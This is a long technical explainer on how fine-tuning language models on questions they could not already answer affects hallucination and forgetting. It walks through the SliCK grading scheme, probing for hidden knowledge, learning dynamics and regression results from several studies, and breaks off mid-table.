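# How unfamiliar fine-tuning examples determine language model answers to unfamiliar queries

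## What an unfamiliar example is and how it is measured

An unfamiliar fine-tuning example is a question paired with a correct answer that the language model could not produce before fine-tuning. Researchers have seen that models that learn such examples begin to get some facts wrong that they previously got right, and that their replies to other unfamiliar questions come to resemble the answers in those examples. To study either effect, researchers first have to determine whether the particular model already knows the answer to each question. There is no standard test for this, and which examples count as unfamiliar depends on the test used.

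A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train it in stages. During pre-training, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In the process, the parameters come to hold many facts. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not very useful for conversation. For example, a base model given a question may answer it or continue with more questions, because both continuations occur in ordinary text (Goldberg, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

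Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model's behaviour more regular. Developers continue training the model on prompts paired with the answers they want, called targets, until it tends to reproduce the targets and respond to new prompts in the same way. Most experiments on unfamiliar examples use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers a short question, such as "Where is Paris located?", without documents or a search tool. The model can therefore answer correctly only by using information stored in its parameters or by guessing.

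The people who write the targets have no list of the facts a base model has learned, so the model will have learned the answers to only some of their questions.

### Two errors under one name

Papers on this subject use the word "hallucination" for two different errors. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for a fine-tuned model's wrong answer to a question that the base model could answer. This error is forgetting, whether the fact is gone from the parameters or is still there but the model no longer recalls it. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a plausible but false guess at a question that was already beyond the base model's knowledge.

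Two questions from the dataset of Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the difference. Their base model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, so a fine-tuned version that gives another name has forgotten a known fact. The same base model never gave the correct answer when asked where Benedict is (the dataset's answer is Hubbard County), so a fine-tuned version that answers "Louisiana" is guessing and hasn't forgotten anything.

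The papers also measure different things. Gekhman and colleagues report accuracy over a whole test set and treat a fall in accuracy as a sign of forgetting. They reason that no person, place or thing in the test set also occurs in the training set, so fine-tuning cannot supply answers the base model lacked. Questions unknown to the base model therefore stay wrong, and any difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models must come from questions the base model knew. Kang and colleagues instead sort the test questions by how unfamiliar they are and record what the model outputs at each level. If a model learned to reply "I don't know" to exactly the questions it cannot answer, its accuracy over the whole test set would not change, because those answers were already wrong, but its outputs on unfamiliar questions would change completely. Results about errors on known questions are therefore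 poor evidence about errors on unfamiliar ones, and vice versa.

### The conjecture that started the work

The suspicion that fine-tuning might teach models to make things up is older than the experiments. Leo Gao set it out in a forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning is training a model to imitate recorded demonstrations, and SFT is a case of it. Gao's worry was about a demonstrator who knows more than the imitator. Write $x$ for what the demonstrator does and $h$ for the information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. The best the model can do is to match the overall distribution of actions,

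$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing $h$ at random from the model's prior and then acting as if it had been observed. So a perfect imitator would guess the missing information and then act with the demonstrator's confidence. Gao added that the failure is silent, because nothing in the output marks the guess.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument about factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described the base model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers out of it. Training on "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the target "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to output what the graph already contains. If the graph has no entry for the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct title, "Solo", teaches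 the model to output an answer that the graph doesn't contain. An invented title would have the same effect, because nothing in the graph distinguishes it from the correct one.

Goldberg, who credits Schulman with the core of the argument, added that training a model on an answer it lacks can have two outcomes. The model may memorise only that question and answer, which does no harm and little good. Or the training may generalise, as developers hope it will, and the model learns to make up answers to other questions too. Goldberg concluded that knowledge-seeking questions need reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers are scored. Some readers who commented on his post were not persuaded. One pointed out that fine-tuning all the weights also changes the stored facts, which makes it more like further pre-training than learning to read from a fixed graph. Another cited a figure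 from OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which supervised models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models further trained with reinforcement learning.

Making progress on the disagreement required data, and an experiment needs a way to tell which training questions a given model could already answer. The conjecture is mostly about guesses on unknown queries, but Gekhman and colleagues, who started from it, measured what happens to known facts.

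### Grading a fact with SliCK

Gekhman and colleagues call their grading scheme SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the public database Wikidata into short questions. Each entry is a triplet of subject, relation and object, and each relation has one question template, such as "Where was [E] born?". They used twelve relations and dropped questions with more than one correct answer. Their model was the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle size in a 2023 family of Google models.

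SliCK assumes that a model knows the answer to a question is $a$ if it generates $a$ when prompted with the question. A base model does not reliably answer a question given alone, so the prompt begins with four solved questions about the same relation. For example, the question about Ron Konopka's occupation follows four questions about other people's occupations, each with its answer. The model then produces one answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step (temperature $T=0$), and sixteen more by random sampling at $T=0.5$. Because the choice of solved questions affects the answer, SliCK repeats this procedure for ten random sets of four. This produces 170 answers per fact (10 greedy and 160 sampled) and more than 15 million for the dataset.

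$P_{\text{Correct}}(q,a;M,T)$ is an estimate of how likely model $M$ is to give the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ at temperature $T$, across random choices of the solved questions. It is the fraction of correct answers among the 10 greedy answers when $T=0$, or among the 160 samples when $T>0$. Four categories follow, with the paper's example questions.

| Category | Condition | Question and correct answer | What the base model produced | Share |
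|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)=1$ | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes every time | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | $0<P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)<1$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan in some runs, Punta Gorda in others | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)=0$ and $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0)>0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
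| Unknown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)=0$ and $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0)=0$ | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas | 36% |

The shares are those the paper states for EntityQuestions. Its counts for the training questions give 24, 25, 17 and 34%, a difference too small to matter. These shares are averages, and they vary widely between relations. Only about 5% of the questions that ask which country something is in are Unknown, compared with 53% of the questions about birthplaces. Part of the reason must be that there are few countries and very many towns.

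Suppose, as an invented example, that the dataset asks "Where was Maren Oduya born?" and gives "Tromsø" as the answer. Under the ten prompts, greedy decoding yields "Oslo" eight times and "Bergen" twice, so $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)=0/10=0$, which rules out the top two categories. "Tromsø" appears in three of the 160 samples, so $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0)=3/160\approx0.019$. Because this is above zero, the fact is WeaklyKnown. If those three samples had also been "Oslo", the fact would be Unknown. If just one of the ten greedy answers had been "Tromsø", it would be MaybeKnown, regardless of the samples.

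Three lucky guesses in 160 draws can move a fact from Unknown to Known. Gekhman and colleagues justify this by arguing that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. That seems too generous for questions with few plausible answers. Suppose a model knew only that Maren Oduya's name sounds Norwegian, and so produced the correct answer, "Tromsø", in 1% of draws. It would then be right at least once in 160 independent draws about 80% of the time. The model may well have guessed that Scott McGrew is a journalist, since its other answers were musician, actor and film director. The WeaklyKnown category probably contains both facts the model faintly remembers and facts it guessed correctly.

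### Unfamiliarity as a score

Kang and colleagues needed a scale more than categories, because they wanted to see how a model's answers changed as questions became less familiar. They too tested their base model, Meta's Llama 2 7B, with a few solved examples in the prompt. They computed different measures from the test for different tasks.

For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D, the unfamiliarity score is the negative log likelihood of the correct letter, $-\log P(\text{correct letter})$. A question scores 0 if the model is certain of the correct letter, and $\log 4\approx1.39$ if the model spreads its probability evenly over the four letters. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the score is the number of wrong answers among 12 sampled answers.

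Kang and colleagues sorted fine-tuning examples into familiar and unfamiliar using a cut-off score of 0.36 on MMLU. On TriviaQA, they called a question unfamiliar if more than 6 of the model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. Both criteria are much looser than SliCK's criterion for Unknown. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.36 corresponds to a probability of about 0.70, so an MMLU question counts as unfamiliar even if the model assigns 65% probability to the right letter. A trivia question that the model gets right in 5 of 12 samples is also unfamiliar by their criterion, but under SliCK it would be at least WeaklyKnown and quite possibly MaybeKnown. The invented birthplace, with 3 correct answers in 160, would likewise be unfamiliar by their criterion but known under SliCK.

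In one set of experiments, the unfamiliar examples are facts that the model never produced in 170 attempts, while in the other they include many facts that it produces fairly often. This difference matters when comparing results. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account best describes entirely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need more work.

### How well the grades hold up

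SliCK counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the dataset's answer. This test is easy to run but strict. For example, it would reject "Minnesota" as the location of Benedict because the dataset's answer is Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. To see how often this happens, Gekhman and colleagues read 100 rejected answers, half of them greedy and half sampled. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were correct at a coarser or finer level of detail. SliCK grades an example Unknown only if all 170 answers are rejected, which protects against occasional mistaken rejections. But if a model always writes a name in a different form from Wikidata's, all 170 rejections can be mistaken.

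A more direct check looks at the test questions after fine-tuning. If Unknown facts really are unknown, a fine-tuned model should still fail on them. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned five models on different selections of examples, one for each SliCK category and one with the natural mixture. With early stopping, which means ending the training at the point of best accuracy on a separate development set, the accuracies on test questions lined up with the grades:

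| Grade of the test question | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.0–98.7% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9–69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5–14.1% |
| Unknown | 0.4–1.8% |

The categories rank in the expected order. Even after far longer training, accuracy on Unknown questions never rose above 3.2%, so fine-tuning on other questions enables the model to answer almost none of them. WeaklyKnown accuracy is much closer to Unknown accuracy than to MaybeKnown accuracy. This would be expected if a fair share of WeaklyKnown questions were classified that way because of lucky guesses, though weak memories would also produce low accuracy.

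Asking the model to judge an answer is an alternative that takes less compute. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues proposed this method, called P(True), in 2022. The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, with "True" and "False" as options, and the score is the probability that the model gives to "True". Kadavath and colleagues had models assess their own answers, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used the dataset's correct answer and labelled a fact unknown when P(True) fell below a threshold. They tried every threshold from 0 to 1. At thresholds where P(True) labelled about as many questions unknown as SliCK does, the fine-tuned model answered a much higher share of them correctly than of SliCK's unknown questions, which means that P(True) labelled more facts unknown that the model could produce. Using fewer than ten prompts in SliCK had a similar but smaller effect, which is some justification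 for the 170 runs.

They call the comparison with P(True) preliminary, and there is another reason for caution. The test is whether a model can produce the answer, which is also what SliCK measures. A score that detects answers a model can recognise but not produce would do badly on this test without being wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which no model can have learned in pre-training, but chose real facts and accepted a few grading errors. If both the subject and the answer are invented, the example is unlike most new knowledge, which tends to concern a subject that already appeared in the model's pre-training data. If the subject is real and only the answer is invented, training may overwrite something the model has learned. For example, if a model learned in pre-training that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, the target "London" contradicts that fact instead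 of adding a new one.

All of these tests deal with one short answer at a time. A biography contains many claims, and each would need its own test because a model may know some and not others.

### What a failed answer leaves open

A model's parameters may hold a fact that decoding never produces, so wrong answers don't prove that the fact is missing. This holds even if the model misses a question 170 times out of 170 and its accuracy after fine-tuning is low, because both results only count outputs.

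Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, went looking for such facts. They replaced the premise behind SliCK with a different definition, in which knowing a fact means ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any function that uses the model to score an answer. Then

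$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big),$$

which is just the fraction of pairs in the right order. A value of 1 is perfect knowledge of the answer. The scoring function can be external, using only the probabilities that the model outputs (P(True) is one of these), or internal. Their internal score came from a probe, a simple linear classifier trained to tell correct from incorrect answers by the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. When the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

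They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, sampling 1,000 answers for each question. The probe found more knowledge than the best external score in every combination of model and relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. P(True) was consistently the best external score. It had performed poorly against SliCK, but ranking answers is a different task from producing them.

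One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidate list had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. "Volvo Buses", the dataset's answer, never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

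Such cases are not very rare. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, they were all wrong but the probe ranked the correct answer first after the researchers added it to the list by hand. The 9% falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the correct answer a probability below 0.01. Dividing 9 by 56 suggests that, for roughly one in six of the questions a model never answers correctly, a probe can pick out the right answer from the model's hidden states. This estimate is rough because a probe can rank the right answer first by luck when there are few wrong candidates, and because these were instruction-tuned models, not the base models that SliCK grades. Still, SliCK would label nearly all of these questions Unknown.

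Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* without examining the models' internals, so they could include commercial models. Their benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model encodes a fact, they give it the original passage up to the word before the answer, then either let it continue the text or add a direct question. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers are right in either version. They count it as known if the model passes the same threshold on four separate questions without the passage, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. For example, a model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

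Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. The models did worst on rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding fell from 99.5% on the most visited Wikipedia pages to 94.5% on the least visited, while recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. When reasoning-trained models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. A fact's grade can therefore depend on whether the test allows reasoning, which SliCK's prompts do not, because they ask for only the answer.

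These percentages do not carry over directly to SliCK. Calderon and colleagues require correct answers to all four questions, so a fact they class as a recall failure might be MaybeKnown under SliCK, where one correct greedy answer in ten is enough. A passage of a hundred words may also help a model guess. But their distinction does apply to SliCK, because an example graded Unknown may contain either a fact that is new to the model or one that it has stored but cannot recall. There is no reason to assume that training has the same effect in both cases.

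How often a fact that a model fails to produce is missing, rather than encoded but not recalled, probably depends on the model's size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that 85% of facts were neither encoded nor known in the model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 23% in the one with 27 billion. The 2024 fine-tuning experiments with Llama 2 7B used a model near the small end of that range, so many of the facts it failed to produce were probably missing.

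## Why unfamiliar examples are learned late in fine-tuning

A model that trains on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions soon gives the target answer to most of the familiar ones, but it needs many more passes through the data to do the same for the unfamiliar ones. This is probably because all the examples teach the same question format, whereas the model has to learn each unfamiliar fact separately.

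### The order of learning in PaLM 2-S

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 examples. They chose this size so that they could fill a whole training set from any single SliCK category. They calculated it by adding up the size of the smallest category in each of their 12 relations (206 for questions about music labels, 553 for questions about where a place is). They varied the share of Unknown examples while keeping the total size and the mix of relations the same. If they had let the mix vary, the sets with more Unknown examples would also have had more questions about birthplaces and fewer about countries.

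They updated all of the model's parameters, using batches of 128 examples and a fixed learning rate of $10^{-5}$ (the learning rate scales the size of each update). One epoch, or one pass through the training set, took about 48 updates, and the full run of 50 epochs took about 2,400. After each epoch they measured accuracy on the development set and counted the training examples the model fitted, meaning those it answered with the target.

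Development accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then the model had fitted most of the Known examples (HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together) but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had fitted all the examples. Whatever the share of Unknown examples, the model fitted them later than the Known ones.

Gekhman and colleagues plot training curves for the separate Known categories but don't give the numerical values. Their test results are a rough substitute, because the test questions cover facts that no training example contained. The table shows two of the five models compared earlier, again at the early-stopping point. One was trained on the natural mixture of categories and the other only on Unknown examples.

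| Grade of the test question | Trained on the natural mixture | Trained only on Unknown examples |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| MaybeKnown | 67.6% | 52.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 14.1% | 6.5% |
| Unknown | 1.8% | 0.6% |

After training on the natural mixture, the model gets nearly every HighlyKnown question right without having seen the fact in training, so it should need to learn almost nothing from a HighlyKnown training example. It gets only 14% of WeaklyKnown questions right without having seen those facts in training either. Although WeaklyKnown examples count as Known, the model probably has to memorise most of them much as it memorises Unknown ones. If so, the boundary between examples learned quickly and those learned slowly falls within the Known group.

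The right-hand column is more surprising because a model trained only on Unknown examples, few of which it had fitted, still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly. It must have learned how to answer this kind of question from those examples before it learned the facts in them.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower, and report that both supported their findings. The results they print, for $10^{-4}$, are test accuracies for different shares of Unknown examples, which is only indirect evidence about the order of learning. (Their caption calls $10^{-4}$ the slower rate, although it is the larger one.)

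They conclude that language models "struggle" to acquire new facts through fine-tuning, and explain in a footnote that they mean slow convergence. The model did eventually fit every Unknown example.

### Two stages in newer models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and left out the two categories in between. The questions covered four relations: the country a place is in, a country's capital, the language of a work and a work's country of origin. They held out another group of HighlyKnown questions from training. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$ and the batch size 16.

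Training had two stages. In the first one or two epochs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the question format. Its accuracy became almost perfect on the Known training examples and peaked at 93% on the held-out questions. It began to learn the new facts only after that. Accuracy on Unknown examples eventually reached about 95%, and as it rose, the model began to miss held-out questions it had answered correctly before. The two larger models went through the same stages, and their first stage lasted "the first few epochs".

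The epoch counts in the two studies are not directly comparable. One epoch is about 1,000 updates for Kaplan and colleagues and 48 for Gekhman and colleagues. The first stage ends after the model has been shown 16,000 to 32,000 examples, while PaLM 2-S reaches its early-stopping point after about 31,000 to 61,000. The selection of examples probably also contributes to the sharp break between the stages. The change would likely be more gradual if the training set included MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown examples.

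Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn the format without the facts, by training only some of its parameters. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and, according to earlier research, store much of the model's factual knowledge. When only the attention layers were trained, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 94.6% accuracy on Known examples and 1.0% on Unknown ones. When only the feed-forward layers were trained, it reached 99.7% and 94.1%. This is good evidence that learning the format can be separated from learning new facts. However, Kaplan and colleagues claim in an appendix that training the whole attention block still teaches the model enough new facts to cause forgetting, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.0% accuracy on Unknown examples.

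### How the loss can fall before the model learns a fact

Fine-tuning reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. It helps to split this loss into two parts. Let $F$ be the event that the model replies in the right form at all, for example with the name of a town when the question asks for a birthplace. Since the target itself has the right form,

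$$-\log P(\text{target}\mid q)=-\log P(F\mid q)-\log P(\text{target}\mid F,q).$$

Every training example reduces the first term for every question. The second term is already small for a familiar question and large for an unfamiliar one.

In a hypothetical example, the model replies in the right form 2% of the time before fine-tuning. When it does, it gives the target answer 90% of the time for a familiar question and 0.5% of the time for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar examples have 100 different answers, all equally common.

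| Point in training | Loss on a familiar example | Loss on an unfamiliar example |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | $-\log(0.02\times0.9)=4.02$ | $-\log(0.02\times0.005)=9.21$ |
| Right form 98% of the time | $-\log(0.98\times0.9)=0.13$ | $-\log(0.98\times0.005)=5.32$ |
| Model also matches how common each answer is | 0.13 | $-\log(0.98\times0.01)=4.63$ |
| Model has memorised the fact | 0.13 | $-\log(0.98\times0.9)=0.13$ |

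By the third row, the loss on the unfamiliar example has halved, but the model has learned none of the unfamiliar facts and would answer about 1% of these questions correctly by chance. A falling loss on unfamiliar examples is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning them. Training accuracy is a better guide, but it can also mislead when some answers are much more common than others, because a model that always gives the most common answer will be right fairly often.

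Much of the delay in learning unfamiliar facts comes from how rarely each one is repeated. Over ten epochs, Gekhman and colleagues' model was trained to give a short answer 61,420 times, but it was trained on each unfamiliar fact only ten times.

### Does research on learning dynamics support this account?

Learning dynamics is the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this one update at a time. Suppose the model trains on question $x$ with target $y$, and $\pi^t(\cdot\mid x')$ is its distribution over next tokens for another question $x'$ at step $t$. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to the first token of a reply, the change is approximately

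$$\Delta\log\pi^t(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}^t(x')\,\mathcal{K}^t(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}^t(x,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\mathcal{G}$ is the prediction gap, which for cross-entropy is the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the model treats the two questions, meaning how much a parameter change that affects its output on one also affects its output on the other. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log probability.

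Once the model has learned the format, the familiar example in the table has a target probability of 0.88, so its gap at the target is 0.12. The unfamiliar example's gap is about 0.99. It therefore gets a larger push toward the target each time the model trains on it, so a weak training signal can't explain why it is learned late.

The delay must come partly from how far the target's probability has to rise, from about 0.01 to nearly 1, and partly from conflict between examples. Training on a question about one person's birthplace raises the probability of one town and lowers that of the others. If $\mathcal{K}$ is large between questions about different people, each example changes the answers to all of them. Changes to the format of the answers add up, but changes to the towns' probabilities largely cancel out once those probabilities match the towns' frequencies in the training data. After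 that, the model can improve only by using what distinguishes one person from another.

Kaplan and colleagues describe this last step with a simplified model of fact storage. They represent the subject by a vector $k$, called its key, and the answer $a$ by an output vector $u_a$. A training step on the fact changes the store by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k^\top,$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The change has its full effect on questions about that subject and little effect on subjects with very different keys. Training on other facts therefore does little to help the model learn this one.

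For very wide networks with small learning rates, $\mathcal{K}$ stays nearly constant during training. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker version for language models, in which the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. They also hypothesize that spillover between examples explains why a fine-tuned model sometimes uses facts from the answer to one question when it answers another. The formula is compatible with late learning of unfamiliar facts, but it is a weak test by itself because it does not give the size of $\mathcal{K}$ between two real questions.

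*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same analysis to the more general finding that networks learn simple, structured patterns faster. A question format is one rule that covers thousands of examples, while no such rule covers a list of unrelated birthplaces.

A stronger test comes from an experiment with facts that researchers made up. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, an employer and a university. They tested the models on sentences that used new wording for people already seen in training. As a baseline they took the loss of an ideal model that knows how common each attribute value is but nothing about any individual. This loss is the entropy of the values,

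$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of people with value $a$. For 100 equally common values it is $\log 100\approx4.61$, almost the same as the third row of the table above.

The models quickly reached this baseline, then stayed there for a while before learning facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The account predicts this order, with general statistics learned before separate facts.

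The plateau may have a different cause, though. Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the models were learning to direct attention from the attribute back to the person's name. To test whether this caused the delay, they saved copies of one model at several points in training and made a new model use a saved copy's attention patterns. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training, when the first model attended mostly to words about the type of attribute, made the new model learn more slowly than untrained patterns did.

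Learning was still slow when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their trained models on new people, even though a pre-trained model can already recall facts about a named subject and so should not face this bottleneck. In the first few hundred updates, the models learned very little about the new people and their accuracy on the old ones collapsed, while their attention patterns hardly changed. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the slow start to overconfidence, because a model that has learned about some people also makes confident wrong predictions about people it has never seen.

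A confident wrong guess can raise the loss considerably. If a model gives 90% probability to a wrong town and divides the rest evenly among 99 others, the right town gets 0.1% and the loss is 6.9, compared with 4.6 for an even guess over 100 towns. The model first has to unlearn its wrong guess, which adds to the delay caused by the difference between shared format and separate facts.

Unknown questions in EntityQuestions may tend to concern obscure subjects with unusual names, which could make them harder to learn for reasons other than the model not knowing the answers. The fictional biographies also remove this doubt, because the same random procedure generates both old and new people, and the model is still slow to learn the new ones.

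### What changes the pace

A higher learning rate makes updates larger for both familiar and unfamiliar examples, so it can shorten the whole run without necessarily changing the order in which the model learns them. Kaplan and colleagues chose their learning rate by weighing how quickly the model learned Unknown facts against how many known facts it began to get wrong.

Restricting the updates can slow the learning of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, learned more slowly but still learned about 95% of the Unknown examples. They also penalized the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. With a moderate penalty, it learned new facts at about the normal speed, but with a penalty 1.5 times as strong, it needed many more epochs. Learning was also much slower when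 the earlier copy was the base model, which had not yet learned the format.

Repetition helps most directly, since each epoch trains the model on every fact again. The distribution of repetitions also matters. In the biography experiments, Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others, with frequency falling as a power of rank. The plateau was shortest when the exponent was between 0.6 and 0.8 (zero would mean equal frequency), but the models learned about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better than keeping either equal or unequal frequencies throughout. Much of this gain probably came from learning the attention patterns early, so the same schedule may help less with a model that already has them.

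Paraphrasing affects what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. Zucchet and colleagues, following Allen-Zhu and Li, consider varied wording essential if a model is to learn a fact it can use elsewhere and not just memorise a sentence. EntityQuestions has one template per relation, so a model that fits an Unknown example has learned to answer one wording of the question and might fail on another. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of phrasings, so their experiments do not show whether models would learn unfamiliar facts earlier with paraphrases.

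Model size seems to have a limited effect on when models learn unfamiliar examples. Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data distribution than on model size, and all three models that Kaplan and colleagues studied learned in the same two stages. There is also little sign of a limit on how many unfamiliar facts a model can learn. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in, it learned all of them.

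## What learning unfamiliar examples does to facts the model already knew

A model can train on unfamiliar examples for several epochs without losing facts it already knew. It starts to lose them as it learns the unfamiliar facts, and by the end of a long run the losses can be large. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed only the unfamiliar examples from the training set.

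### Varying and then removing the Unknown examples

Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S models on sets with 0% to 100% Unknown examples, then tested them on 10,481 other questions about the same twelve relations. At every training length they tried, accuracy fell as the Unknown share rose. Training past the early-stopping point usually lowered accuracy too, especially for the sets with the most Unknown examples.

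This result does not yet show that Unknown examples do harm. The training sets are all the same size, so each added Unknown example replaces a Known one. A model trained on a half-Unknown set sees only 3,071 Known examples and may do worse for that reason alone.

So they made a second version of each set by deleting the Unknown examples without replacing them. A set with 25% Unknown examples shrank to three-quarters of its size. Deleting the Unknown examples should raise accuracy if they are harmful and leave it unchanged if they are merely useless.

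The effect of Unknown examples depended on how long the model trained. At early stopping, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. At convergence (here, after 50 epochs), models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than models trained only on Known ones, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of Unknown examples. The models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so long training does little damage by itself.

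Deleting half of the examples also halves the number of updates in 50 epochs, from about 2,400 to about 1,200, so the models trained on the smaller sets had fewer updates in which to get worse. This probably does not explain the gap, because the model trained on a full-size set that had no Unknown examples to begin with also stayed nearly stable over about 2,400 updates.

Adding data can also lower accuracy when training sets are much smaller. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples performed up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240. Performance also varied by more than 12% depending on how well the model already knew the facts in the training data. This second finding is more relevant to unfamiliar examples, because a larger training set can differ in other ways, including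 the number of updates.

### A linear model of the loss

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated how accuracy changes with the number of examples the model has fitted. After every epoch of every run, they recorded the test accuracy, the number of Known examples fitted ($N_{\text{kn}}$) and the number of Unknown examples fitted ($N_{\text{unk}}$). They then fitted a linear regression, in which $|D|$ is the size of the training set:

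$$\text{Accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{kn}}\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}+\beta_{\text{unk}}\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

The estimates were $\beta_0=36.9$, $\beta_{\text{kn}}=7.3$ and $\beta_{\text{unk}}=-8.3$, with $R^2=0.86$, so the equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across these measurements. Accuracy rises as the model fits more Known examples and falls by a similar amount as it fits more Unknown ones.

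Take a training set that is half Unknown, and suppose the model has fitted all of the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones, which is roughly its state at early stopping. The equation gives

$$36.9+7.3(0.5)-8.3(0.05)\approx40.1.$$

Once the model has fitted all of the Unknown examples as well, it gives

$$36.9+7.3(0.5)-8.3(0.5)=36.4.$$

The measured accuracies for this training set were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. The equation gets the size of the fall about right (3.7 points against 4.2), but both of its predictions are two or three points too low. Applying it to three training sets at convergence shows a pattern in the errors:

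| Training set | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
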